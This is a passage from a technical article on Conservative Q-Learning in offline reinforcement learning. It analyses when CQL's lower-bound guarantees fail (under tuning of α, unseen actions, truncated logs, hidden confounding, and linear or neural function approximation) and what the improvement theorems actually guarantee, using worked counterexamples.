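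The automatic rule raises α when the gap between the smoothed maximum of the Q-values and their average over recorded actions is larger than τ, a budget that the designer chooses. When the gap is smaller than τ, the rule lowers α towards zero, and the lower bound then has no protection against sampling error. Neither the gap nor τ measures how many records there are or how far the policy is from the data in the sense of D_CQL.

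The results depended strongly on τ. With τ = 2, α sometimes reached the millions and estimates fell to around −1,000,000. On datasets of human demonstrations, τ = 5 gave lower bounds, but with τ = 10 some Q-values rose above 1,000,000. The researchers chose among these settings by looking at the predicted Q-values on recorded data, which requires no trials in the environment. They could spot an estimate of a million this way, but not one that was too high by 10.

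The α that the bound needs also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by 10, the error term grows tenfold and the mismatch term stays the same, so α must grow tenfold too. One reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper called this dependence on scale a main weakness. In the loss, α sets the weight of a plain difference of Q-values relative to a squared difference, and the typical size of Q-values varies from problem to problem. The reviewer thought the automatic rule for setting α only moves the difficulty to choosing τ.

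Another reviewer asked how anyone could set α in advance when the threshold depends on π and training keeps changing π. The designer can compute the threshold when evaluating a single policy, but no fixed α works for every policy during training, because the mismatch term can be arbitrarily close to zero. The reviewer later noted that the reply from Kumar and colleagues had skipped this point, and the conference accepted their paper on the condition that they clarify what remained open.

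Kumar and colleagues added a note to the revised preprint that one can always choose a worst-case α by using the largest possible Q-value. This removes the dependence on the current Q-values, which appears in some of their other theorems, but not the dependence on the policy, so it does not settle the question. They also describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of records, N, so that it fades as data accumulate. With a fixed α, that penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the sampling error only in proportion to 1/√N, so the error eventually exceeds the penalty. They therefore let α grow in proportion to N, which cancels the division, although growth in proportion to √N would have been enough to keep pace with the error.

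### A failure that the data do not contain

The constant C presents another difficulty. Suppose an action ends the run and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, so its true average reward is −9.1. A log of ten runs contains this action five times and another action five times. The risky action gave a reward of 1 all five times, which happens with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

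For the policy that always takes the risky action, the mismatch term is 1 × (1/0.5 − 1) = 1. When the action never fails in the log, the two-sided estimate is therefore 1 − α, which is above the policy's true value for any α below 10.1. In the other 41 percent of such logs, the action fails at least once and the observed average is −19.2 or lower, which is below the true value even without a penalty.

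This does not contradict the theorem, because its assumption holds if C is large enough. The observed average is off by 10.1 after five samples, so C_r must be at least 10.1 × √5, or about 22.6. But a designer could not infer that number from the log, because the five recorded rewards are identical and their estimated variance is zero.

A designer who already knows that rewards range from −100 to 1 can use Hoeffding's inequality to choose α. After five samples, the inequality allows for an error of up to 61 at 95 percent confidence, so an α of 61 would be safe for this policy. The range has to come from knowledge of the task. Kumar and colleagues mention the same problem for transitions, since the data may contain only a favourable outcome when outcomes are random.

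If all ten logged runs had used the risky action, the policy would match the data exactly and the mismatch term would be zero. With probability 0.35, none of the runs would fail and the estimate would be 1 for every α. In this respect, a log with only one action gives less protection than a mixed one. The one-sided penalty would still subtract α from the estimate.

More trials help, but the rarer the failure, the more trials are needed to see it. It takes 29 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure if failures occur one time in ten, and 2,995 if they occur one time in a thousand.

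### Actions missing from the data

If μ gives positive probability to an action that has no records, the ratio μ/π̂_β divides by zero, so the penalty is undefined and training can lower the action's Q-value without limit. The estimated value of any policy that gives the action positive probability then falls toward minus infinity, which is technically a lower bound but is useless for judging the policy.

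If μ avoids an action missing from the data but π takes it, neither part of the loss changes that action's Q-value, which stays at its initial value. Theorem 3.1 allows μ to differ from π. The submitted version required only that μ keep to recorded actions, yet claimed a bound for all actions. A reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper pointed out that this could not be right. The revised preprint adds the condition that every action appears in the data at every recorded state.

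This condition applies to the observed action frequencies, so it can fail even when the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action. If the policy takes an action 1 percent of the time, the probability that the action never appears in 100 visits to a state is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. Among a thousand states with 100 visits each, the action would be missing at about 366.

The condition always fails when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, because a finite log contains almost none of the infinitely many possible actions. States also seldom repeat exactly, so a typical recorded state has only one recorded action. The implementation by Kumar and colleagues estimates the penalty at each state from 20 sampled actions, 10 drawn uniformly at random and 10 from the current policy. Almost surely, the data contain none of these 20 actions at that state.

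In practice, the Q-values of unrecorded actions stay finite because a neural network ties them to the Q-values of similar recorded actions. One reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper criticised this reliance on how the Q-function generalises, arguing that it isn't obviously better than earlier methods' reliance on a good model of the behaviour policy. With the added condition, the theorem for tabular Q-functions is correct but doesn't cover continuous actions.

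### States without a recorded continuation

The Bellman target uses the value of the next state. If the log ends at that state, the dataset contains no action taken there, so training uses that state's Q-values in targets but never corrects them.

Suppose the delivery robot's log ends whenever the robot enters a lift, because the recorder loses its signal. Entering the lift gives a reward of 1, but the lift often jams, so the true value of being inside it is −50. The log has no steps from inside the lift, so in a table that starts at zero, the lift's value stays at zero. With γ = 0.99, the true value of entering is 1 − 49.5 = −48.5, while the estimate is 1 minus any penalty at the previous state. If the recorded runs always took the lift and the policy does too, the penalty is zero and the estimate is 49.5 too high.

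The problem arises when a time limit or a fault cuts the recording short and the task would have continued. It does not arise when a run really ends, because the value of a finished run is zero by definition. Starting the table at −100, the lowest possible value, would make the lift's value safe but would also make every run whose recording was cut short look disastrous.

A reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper pointed out that the proof divided by the number of records of the next state and action, which might be zero. The revised preprint instead sets the error term at an unrecorded pair to "a very large but finite value" of at least 2R_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, that minimum is 200, the gap between the best and worst possible values. The inequality then holds, but if a path leads straight to such a pair, the penalty must be about 200 to guarantee that the estimate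 is a lower bound.

Another reviewer objected to the statement that offline reinforcement learning does not suffer from a shift in states, because the learned policy can reach unfamiliar states once it runs. The revised wording limits the statement to the training of the Q-function, but this is still too strong, as the lift example shows. The theorems also cover only recorded states, so they don't apply to a run that starts from a loading bay that isn't in the log.

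### Penalties on simulated states

*COMBO*, by Yu, Kumar and colleagues, uses simulation to reach states outside the dataset. It first trains a model of the environment on the dataset, then runs the current policy inside the model to generate new states and actions. The loss lowers the Q-values of simulated state-action pairs and raises those of recorded pairs. It also fits the Q-values to Bellman targets on a mixture of the two, with a fraction f of recorded data.

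Let ρ be the frequency of each state-action pair in the simulation, d its frequency in the dataset, and d_f = f·d + (1 − f)·ρ the mixture. In a table, the update is

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a) = y(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

The weight β has the same role as α in CQL. The frequencies now cover states as well as actions, so the penalty also falls on states that appear more often under the policy than in the data. Suppose there are two state-action pairs, with d = (0.8, 0.2), ρ = (0.4, 0.6) and f = 0.5. The update raises the first pair's value by 0.67β and lowers the second's by β. The average value falls by 0.33β over the simulation and rises by 0.33β over the dataset.

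CQL's lower bound holds at each recorded state if α is large enough. Yu and colleagues' bound is weaker in this respect, because they prove it only for the average value over the states in which runs begin. They show that the estimated values of some recorded states may be too high, but they count this as an advantage because the estimates are less pessimistic overall.

The sampling error now has the factor f in front of it, and a new term enters with the factor 1 − f:

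$$|r-\hat r_{\text{model}}| + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(T,\hat T_{\text{model}})$$

D_TV is the total variation distance between the true next-state probabilities and the model's. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, it is multiplied by 198, so a model that misplaces 5 percent of the probability contributes 9.9 per step, as much as the sampling error from 100 visits. Using only simulated data (f = 0) does not solve the problem, because the average penalty over the simulation is then zero. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the required β may be quite large.

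A user also can't easily find out how wrong the model is. On two simulated robot tasks that required behaviour unlike the recorded behaviour, Yu and colleagues found that a common uncertainty estimate, the largest variance predicted by any of several separately trained models, predicted the model's true errors poorly. They took this as a reason not to use uncertainty estimates in their method, but the bound still depends on the model's error. With simulation, a user therefore no longer needs records of every relevant state, but does need a model that is accurate in those states.

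### Changed dynamics

All of these results compare the estimate with the policy's value in the environment that produced the data. If the environment changes before the policy runs, the theorems apply only to the original environment.

A change in the transition probabilities between recording and deployment has the same effect as an inaccurate model, so the model-error term in COMBO's bound shows how much such a change can matter. If the change moves 1 percent of the probability at each step, it can lower the value by up to 1.98 per step, or 198 over a long run, in a task whose values span 200. More data from before the change does not reduce this figure. A penalty that happens to be larger than the loss will offset it, but a policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour has almost no penalty and can lose just as much value.

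Robust methods address this by specifying a set of possible environments and planning for the worst of them. Kumar and colleagues say these methods tend to be highly conservative and expect CQL to be less so, partly because it does not try to guard against environments other than the one in the data.

### Hidden causes of the recorded actions

The averages in the data can also mislead, even when nothing changes and the dataset is infinite, because an unobserved factor may influence both the decisions and their outcomes. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) calls this problem hidden confounding and says that many offline methods overlook it.

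Suppose the log comes from people steering the delivery robot. They could see whether the corridor was crowded, but the log doesn't record it. On half the days the corridor was clear, and they took it for a reward of 10. On the other days it was crowded, and they took the ramp for a reward of 2. Taking the crowded corridor would have given a reward of −10, but nobody tried it, so every corridor trip in the log has a reward of 10.

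A policy that cannot see the crowd and always takes the corridor earns 10 on half the days and −10 on the rest, so its true value is 0. The log contains both actions equally often, so the mismatch term is 1 and CQL's estimate is 10 − α, which is too high for any α below 10. The concentration assumption fails because the average reward in the log does not approach the average the policy would earn, even as more records of the same kind are added.

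"Nonidentifiable" means that the data cannot reveal the true effect of an action. The robot's log would look the same in a building where the corridor always gives a reward of 10. The policy's true value there would be 10 instead of 0, and no calculation from the log alone can tell the two buildings apart. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* estimates the uncertainty that hidden factors cause, which it calls delphic uncertainty, and reports that accounting for it during learning produces better policies. CQL has no comparable term, since its penalty depends only on how often the policy and the data choose each action.

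## Does the bound hold with linear features or neural networks?

A table is impractical when the states are camera images or the actions are motor torques. CQL then has to compute Q-values from a smaller number of shared parameters. In the simplest version, a designer describes each state and action by a list of numbers called features, F(s, a), and the Q-value is their weighted sum:

$$Q(s,a) = w\cdot F(s,a)$$

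Training adjusts only the weights w, so changing one Q-value changes others. Suppose the delivery robot's only feature is the length of the route, which is 20 metres for the corridor and 10 for the ramp. The corridor's Q-value is then always twice the ramp's. The two-sided penalty is meant to lower one action's value while raising the other's, but it cannot do so with this feature.

### Theorem D.1

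Kumar and colleagues extend the two-sided bound to linear features in an appendix. Three averages over the dataset's states are enough to write the result down. Let v be the average feature vector when the policy π chooses the actions, u the average feature vector of the recorded actions, and G the average of the matrix FFᵀ over the recorded pairs. With μ = π and no sampling error, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

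$$w^{k+1} = G^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_D[F\,y] \;-\; \alpha\,G^{-1}(v-u)$$

The first term is an ordinary least-squares fit to the Bellman targets y, and the second is the effect of the penalty.

Kumar and colleagues assume that G has an inverse, which means no feature is redundant on the data. In a table, this means the data must include every action at every recorded state. The assumption is much easier to satisfy with fewer features than actions, and it can hold even if some actions are missing from the data.

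The policy's estimated value, averaged over the dataset's states, is v·w. The penalty therefore lowers it by α times

$$v^\top G^{-1}(v-u)$$

which is the average penalty per unit of α. By Theorem D.1, the average estimate after round k + 1 is at or below the average that exact tabular updates would give, provided that

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \max\left(\frac{\text{average overestimate from the linear fit}}{v^\top G^{-1}(v-u)},\; 0\right)$$

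The numerator is how much the unpenalised fit exceeds the exact value when the features cannot represent that value. The formula printed in the theorem weights both averages by the recorded actions, but the formula here uses the policy's actions, as does the preceding step of the proof.

This bound is weaker than the tabular one because it averages over states as well as over the policy's actions. If two states are equally common in the data, a value estimate that is 10 too high in one and 10 too low in the other satisfies the bound.

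Kumar and colleagues add that if the features can represent the true values exactly, the numerator is zero and any α above zero is enough. That conclusion requires that the average penalty is never negative, which they argue in their proof.

### A counterexample with one feature

A small task shows that it can be. The task has one state and two actions, each of which ends the run. The first action gives a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1, and the data contain both actions equally often. The single feature equals 2 for the first action and 1 for the second, so a weight of w = 1 represents both true values exactly. The policy under evaluation always takes the second action, so its true value is 1.

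The policy's average Q-value is w, and the average over recorded actions is 1.5w. The loss is therefore

$$\alpha\,(w - 1.5w) + \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12(2w-2)^2 + \tfrac12(w-1)^2\Big] = -0.5\,\alpha w + 1.25\,(w-1)^2$$

Its derivative is zero at w = 1 + 0.2α, which is also the policy's estimated value. At α = 5 the estimate is 2, twice the true value, and a larger α increases the overestimate. With a tabular Q-function, the same penalty would give an estimate of 1 − α.

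The penalty pushes the second action's value down and the first action's value up. Both values depend on the same weight, and the first action's feature is twice as large, so the net push is upward.

The proof makes a mistake in finding the smallest possible penalty. Kumar and colleagues solve for a policy at which the derivative is zero, find that the penalty there is zero, and conclude that it is never negative. In this task, a policy that takes the first action with probability p has an average penalty of (1 + p)(p − 0.5)/2.5. This is zero at p = 0.5, where the policy matches the data, but it falls below zero as p decreases, reaching −0.2 at p = 0.

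An α can meet the threshold even when the lower bound fails. Suppose the second reward is 0.5 instead of 1, so that the feature no longer fits the rewards exactly. Without a penalty, the best weight is 0.9 and the policy's value is overestimated by 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by −0.2 gives −2, which the formula replaces with 0. Every nonnegative α therefore meets the threshold, but the estimate is 0.9 + 0.2α, which always exceeds the true value of 0.5.

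The one-sided penalty avoids this problem. It doesn't subtract an average, so it lowers the policy's average by α times vᵀG⁻¹v, which is never negative. In the original example, the estimate becomes 1 − 0.4α.

### Adding a constant feature

For a single update, the two-sided penalty works again if some combination of the features equals 1 for every state and action. The easiest way to ensure this is to include a feature that is always 1, like the intercept in a regression.

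Let c be the weights of that combination, so that c·F(s, a) = 1 everywhere. Multiplying G by c averages F times 1 over the data, which gives u. Hence G⁻¹u = c, and

$$v^\top G^{-1}u = v\cdot c = 1, \qquad u^\top G^{-1}u = u\cdot c = 1$$

The average penalty is then vᵀG⁻¹v − 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality supplies the missing step:

$$1 = \big(v^\top G^{-1}u\big)^2 \;\le\; \big(v^\top G^{-1}v\big)\big(u^\top G^{-1}u\big) = v^\top G^{-1}v$$

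So the average penalty cannot be negative. With a table, which can always represent a constant function, this penalty equals the mismatch term D_CQL averaged over the dataset's states. Adding a constant feature to the counterexample gives the learner two weights for two actions, so it is as flexible as a table and its estimate becomes 1 − α.

The penalty now depends only on average features, so it can be zero even when the policy is far from the data. Suppose three actions are equally frequent in the data, and each has two features, a constant and a number (1, 2 or 3). A policy that always takes the action numbered 2 has the same average features as the data. In a table, its mismatch term would be 2, but here its average penalty is zero for every α, so the penalty cannot offset any sampling error.

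The pointwise bound from the one-sided penalty does not hold even with a constant feature. If the policy always takes the third of these actions, the penalty tilts the fitted line, which lowers the third action's value by 2.5α but raises the first action's value by 0.5α.

### From one update to the next

The constant feature ensures that one update does not raise the average. Kumar and colleagues then extend their result to every round by induction, but the induction has a separate gap.

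In a table, the induction works because the estimate is a lower bound at every state, so every Bellman target is at or below its exact counterpart. A lower bound on an average doesn't ensure this, because the next states in the Bellman targets may not occur in the same proportions as the states in the dataset, and an estimate that is too high in one state can enter the targets of many others.

A task with three states shows the gap. State A has two actions with rewards of 5 and 3, and state B has two actions with rewards of 0. All four actions end the run. State C has a single action, which gives no reward and leads to B. The discount factor is 0.9. The data contain the three states equally often, and both actions equally often in A and in B. The policy always takes the better action in A and matches the data in B.

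One feature marks state C, another marks states A and B, and a third equals the immediate reward. The first two add up to 1 everywhere, so the constant is available, and the features represent the true values exactly. With α = 4.5 and estimates that start at the true values, the updates give:

| State | True value | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
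| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The first update lowers the average, as the Cauchy–Schwarz argument guarantees. It lowers A's value by 1.5 but raises B's by 1, because the two states share weights. The second update passes B's error on to C, which leaves the average above the true one. Further updates change nothing. The final average is too high by about 0.03α for every α above zero, so no positive α restores the lower bound.

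*A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) describes the same mechanism for a different pessimistic method. In that method, the error of an estimate follows a recursion like the Bellman update, with the new error in place of the reward and the errors at later states in place of future value.

Later work has sometimes cited the linear result in a stronger form than Theorem D.1. In *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024) write that for some α, CQL's estimate is a lower bound at every state, and they cite Kumar and colleagues for the proof. Their setting is a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. Since the probabilities of all next states add up to 1, a constant is in the span of the features, which rules out the one-feature counterexample. The three-state counterexample still applies,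 because it is also a linear MDP if the end of a run counts as a next state. For the policy evaluated there, the estimate at B is too high by 2α/9 for every positive α.

### Bounds that avoid the induction gap

A lower bound at every state is possible with linear features. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves one for a method that subtracts a penalty from each Q-value instead of adding it to the loss. The penalty at each state and action is large enough to cover the possible error of the linear fit there, and it is larger where the data contain little information about that combination of features. The proof works backwards from the last step of a run. If the estimates at step h + 1 are at or below the best policy's values in every state, then so are the targets at step h, and the penalty covers the new fitting error. Theorem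 D.1 lacks this condition on the next states.

Another method avoids updating from one estimate to the next. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers all the available functions that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, and takes the one with the lowest value at the initial state s₀. For every policy π considered,

$$\min_f f(s_0,\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}}{1-\gamma}$$

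Here J(π) is the policy's true value at the start of an episode, and ε_F measures how badly the best available function violates the Bellman equation. If an available function satisfies the equation exactly, the estimate is a lower bound. Otherwise the bound can allow a large overestimate, such as 10 when γ = 0.99 and the average squared violation is 0.01.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) analyse CQL itself in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, for runs of fixed length from a single starting state. They assume "admissible" data, in which each later state appears as often as the recorded transitions lead to it. Complete runs from one behaviour policy have this property on average. If we add up each state's estimated value minus its successor's over all the data, the intermediate values cancel and only the starting state's value remains.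 An average over the dataset can therefore control the estimate at the start, even if the estimates for individual states in between are wrong.

In the three-state example, whether the estimates are too high on average depends on which states are averaged. The data could come from complete runs, half starting in A and half in C. The final estimates average 2.2 over those two starting states, below the true average of 2.5, but their average over the whole dataset is too high.

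However, Liu and colleagues prove a weaker result about the estimate than CQL's original claim. They also assume that the available functions include the best policy's Q-function and can represent the necessary Bellman targets. Under these assumptions, the starting estimate is at most the best policy's value plus an error term, where values include a deduction for departing from a reference policy. The estimate can therefore exceed the learned policy's value. For example, if the best policy's value is 10 and the learned policy's value is 2, the result allows an estimate of 9. Liu and colleagues use this bound as a step towards a separate guarantee about how well the learned policy performs.

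### Neural networks: Theorem D.2

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but over a small enough change it behaves almost as if it were. Theorem D.2 uses this to extend the linear result. Kumar and colleagues assume that each round consists of one small gradient step on the loss, with step size η, instead of a full minimisation. They then replace the network by its linear approximation around the current parameters, so that the gradients of the Q-values take the place of the features:

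$$\hat Q^{k+1} \approx \hat Q^k + \eta\, M D\,(y-\hat Q^k) \;-\; \eta\,\alpha\, M D\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_\beta}-1\right)$$

D is a diagonal matrix holding each state-action pair's share of the data. M is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix whose entries measure how much a step that raises one Q-value also raises another. The linear approximation is standard for very wide networks and small step sizes. As before, the theorem bounds an average over the dataset's states and requires an invertible matrix, which is now built from the gradients.

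The proof relies on an analysis like that of Theorem D.1 to conclude that the last term reduces the policy's value, so that a suitable α can offset any overestimate from the network. It therefore repeats the earlier mistake. Many networks do contain a constant in the relevant sense, because their last layer adds a trainable number to every output, and the output's gradient with respect to that number is always 1. But the Cauchy–Schwarz repair relied on the matrix G⁻¹, which comes from fully minimising the loss and does not appear in a single gradient step.

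A table is enough to show the difference. It is a special case of Theorem D.2 in which M is the identity matrix and the linear approximation is exact. Take one state in which the data contain two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that takes them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. One gradient step on the penalty raises the first action's value by 0.2ηα and lowers the second's by the same amount. The policy's average rises by

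$$(0.7\times 0.2 - 0.3\times 0.2)\,\eta\alpha = 0.08\,\eta\alpha$$

Full minimisation would lower it by 0.44α, because the rare action's value would fall by 2α rather than 0.2α. A gradient step changes a rare action's value slowly because few records contribute to the change.

More steps eventually correct the overestimate. If each action ends the run, the estimates start at the true values and the step size is 0.1, the policy's average estimate stays too high for 27 steps and falls below the true value on the 28th. In real training, though, the targets and the policy keep changing. Kim and Oh's experiments use a million gradient steps, and a linear approximation that is accurate for one step may not describe the cumulative effect of all of them.

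In their closing discussion, Kumar and colleagues list tables, linear features and some non-linear cases as proved, and leave a rigorous analysis with deep networks "for future work". In 2026, Liu and colleagues presented theirs as the first analysis of CQL with function approximation, which means estimating values from shared parameters. Their analysis assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss within a given class of functions, so it does not describe a network part-way through gradient training. Kim and Oh recently extended the lower bound, but their error terms depend on how often each state-action pair appears in the data, as in a table, so the extension does not cover the neural networks used in the algorithm they test.

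## Is a policy with a lower-bounded value a good or safe policy?

Assigning every policy the lowest possible value gives a valid lower bound, but it doesn't help a learner choose between policies. Whether a valid bound leads to a good policy depends on how the learner uses it and how far the bound falls below the true values of the alternatives.

### What maximising a lower bound achieves

Suppose V̂(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy the learner considers, and the learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. Then for any rival policy π′,

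$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi') \;=\; V(\pi') - \mathrm{gap}(\pi')$$

The learned policy can be worse than a rival policy by at most the amount by which the rival's estimated value falls short of its true value. With exact averages, this gap is α times the discounted sum of the mismatch terms along the rival's path.

Suppose the delivery robot is back at the junction, where the corridor earns 10 and the ramp earns 2, but 90 of the 100 logged runs now take the ramp. The behaviour policy is then worth 2.8. For a policy that takes the corridor with probability p, the two-sided estimate is

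$$\hat V(p) = 2 + 8p - \alpha\,\frac{(p-0.1)^2}{0.09}$$

With α = 1, the estimate is highest at p = 0.46, where it is 4.24 and the true value is 5.68. Always taking the corridor would earn 10, but its mismatch term is 9, so its estimate is only 1. Comparing the learned policy with that one, the inequality guarantees it a value of at least 1. Comparing it with the behaviour policy, whose mismatch term is zero, guarantees at least 2.8. CQL's guarantee is therefore weaker in comparisons with policies that differ from the data, even when those policies are good.

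The argument also requires each estimate to be a lower bound on the value of its own policy. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a method bounds the best achievable value instead. Suppose the data are consistent with two possibilities. Either action x earns 1 and action y earns 0, or x earns 0.49 and y earns 0.51. The method adopts the second possibility, because its best action earns less, and therefore chooses y. If the first possibility is true, 0.51 is a correct lower bound on the best achievable value, but y earns 0. A method that compared the worst case of each action would choose x, which earns at least 0.49.

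### What CQL maximises: Theorem 3.5

With a finite dataset, the learner's calculations describe an empirical environment M̂, whose rewards and transition probabilities are the averages in the data. Let J(π, M̂) be the expected discounted return of π in that environment, and J(π, M) its return in the real one. By Theorem 3.5 of Kumar and colleagues, the policy with the highest two-sided CQL estimate is

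$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; J(\pi,\hat M) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)\big]$$

Here d^π is the share of discounted time that π spends in each state of the empirical environment M̂. The proof uses the fact that the two-sided update is an ordinary Bellman update with α(π/π̂_β − 1) subtracted from the reward. Its fixed point is therefore the policy's exact value in M̂ under this modified reward.

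CQL places no explicit restriction on the policy, but the theorem shows that its penalty works much like one. Theorem 3.4 describes the same effect in terms of Q-values. For a large enough α, the average CQL Q-value under the behaviour policy minus the average under μ is larger than the same difference in true Q-values. The policy computed from CQL's Q-values therefore stays closer to the data.

In practice, training updates the policy while holding the Q-values fixed, instead of directly searching for the maximum in Theorem 3.5, so each update ignores the larger penalty that the new policy will incur. At p = 0.46, the corridor's Q-value is 6.4 and the ramp's is 2.4, so the next update moves the policy further towards the corridor. The Q-values become equal only at p = 0.82, where both are 2.8. If training settles there, the policy's true value is 8.56, which is higher than that of the theorem's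 policy because the corridor is the better route, but its estimated value of 2.8 is no higher than the value of the behaviour policy.

### Improvement over the behaviour policy: Theorem 3.6

The behaviour policy has a mismatch of zero, so π* must do at least as well as it in the empirical environment. Theorem 3.6 carries this comparison over to the real environment, with a slack ζ for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

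$$J(\pi^*,M) \ge J(\hat\pi_\beta,M) - \zeta$$

$$\zeta = 2\left(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{N(s)}}\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)+1}\right] - \Big(J(\pi^*,\hat M)-J(\hat\pi_\beta,\hat M)\Big)$$

The positive part allows for the difference between the empirical environment and the real one. C_r and C_T are the constants for errors in rewards and transitions, |A| is the number of actions, and N(s) is the number of records of state s. Transition errors carry the factor 1/(1 − γ)² because they lead to the wrong states, which changes every later reward too. The mismatch term is included because a policy that departs from the data relies on actions with fewer records.

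ζ is an allowance for sampling error minus the policy's improvement over the behaviour policy, as measured in the data. Kumar and colleagues show that this measured improvement is at least α/(1 − γ) times the average mismatch. If it exceeds the allowance, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

At the junction, each run ends after one action, so γ can be set to 0. The table assumes that C_r = 3 and that the logged averages are exact. The behaviour policy has a value of 2.8.

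| α | Probability of the corridor | True value | Estimated value | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 6.4 | −4.52 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 5.68 | 4.24 | −1.55 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 3.09 | 2.94 | 0.57 |

With α = 1, the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 1.55. With α = 10, it allows a loss of 0.57.

In this example, a larger α reduces the minimum improvement, even though the formula for that minimum multiplies the mismatch by α. A larger α also pulls the policy towards the data, which shrinks the mismatch in proportion to 1/α², so α times the mismatch shrinks in proportion to 1/α. The allowance for sampling error doesn't vanish, because it contains the square root of D_CQL + 1. ζ is therefore positive even if the learned policy is identical to the behaviour policy and so cannot be worse than it.

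The guarantee is empty when ζ is at least as large as the difference between the behaviour policy's value and the lowest possible value. This happens easily in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, two actions, 100 records per state, a mismatch of 1 everywhere, and C_r = C_T = 1, the allowance for sampling error is 4,000, while all possible values lie within a range of 200. No measured improvement could offset an allowance that large. Reducing it to 200 requires 40,000 records per state, and reducing it to 10 requires 16 million.

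The proof also has a gap. The allowance contains a factor of 2 because both policies' values are subject to sampling error, and Kumar and colleagues use the learned policy's error as an upper bound on the behaviour policy's. This bound holds at any single state, but it can fail overall because the two policies may visit different states. Suppose 100 logged runs turn left and reach the same state, while another 100 turn right and reach 100 different states. A learned policy that always turns left reaches a state where 1/√N is 0.1. For the behaviour policy, 1/√N after the turn averages 0.55. Giving each policy its own error term repairs the theorem but makes the allowance larger in cases like this one.

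Even a small ζ guarantees only that the learned policy is not much worse than the one that produced the data. This guarantee is useful if the data comes from skilled operators, but very weak if it comes from a robot choosing actions at random.

### Penalties that shrink as data accumulate

With α fixed at 1, the learned policy takes the corridor at the junction 46 percent of the time and earns 4.32 less than the best policy. Adding more runs to the log in the same proportions changes neither figure. If α is instead 10/√N, where N is the number of runs, the policy always takes the corridor once N reaches 625.

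Lower-confidence-bound methods, such as the rule from Chen and colleagues described earlier, build this shrinkage into the penalty b_a that they subtract from each observed average r̄_a. Suppose every observed average is within b_a of the true mean r_a. If a* is the best action and â is the one the method picks, then

$$r_{a^*} \;\le\; (\bar r_{a^*} - b_{a^*}) + 2b_{a^*} \;\le\; (\bar r_{\hat a} - b_{\hat a}) + 2b_{a^*} \;\le\; r_{\hat a} + 2b_{a^*}$$

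The loss is at most twice the penalty on the best action. The penalty counts twice because it is subtracted from the action's observed average, which may already be too low by up to the same amount. With 1,000 samples of the best action, the penalty in the earlier example is about 0.1, so the loss is at most about 0.2. With 100,000 samples, the loss is at most about 0.02. The number of samples of the worse action doesn't affect this limit.

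Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, proved this guarantee and extended it to tasks with many states and steps. They measure coverage by C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the data. C* is 1 if the data come from the best policy itself, and infinite if they omit something that policy does. For S states and N recorded transitions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

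$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

when C* is not extremely close to 1. Chen and colleagues present a later method that needs only the third power of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that cuts the required amount of data by a factor of 10,000. In both results, the data need to cover only the best policy, not every policy.

Jin, Yang and Wang generalised the penalty in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). Their method, pessimistic value iteration, can subtract any quantity that is, with high probability, at least as large as the error in the Bellman target at each state and action. Exploration methods often add such a quantity to encourage the learner to try uncertain actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that subtracting it makes the policy avoid regions that the data covers poorly, even when their true value might be high.

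*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) helps to explain why the penalty should shrink as data accumulate. It shows that a learner without pessimism may need data that are informative about every policy, because it could pick any policy whose value it overestimates. The paper recommends choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world. More data rule out more possible worlds, so the worst remaining one moves closer to the real one. A penalty based on uncertainty about which world is real therefore shrinks, unlike CQL's penalty with a fixed α.

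Even a valid lower confidence bound isn't always the best basis for choosing an action. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that when there is only one state and the best action makes up more than half of the data, picking the most frequent action does better than choosing by the lower bound. If the best action makes up 60 percent of 1,000 samples, the chance of picking a different one is below two in a billion. This rule helps only if the learner already knows that the best action makes up most of the data.

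### The 2026 guarantee for a variant of CQL

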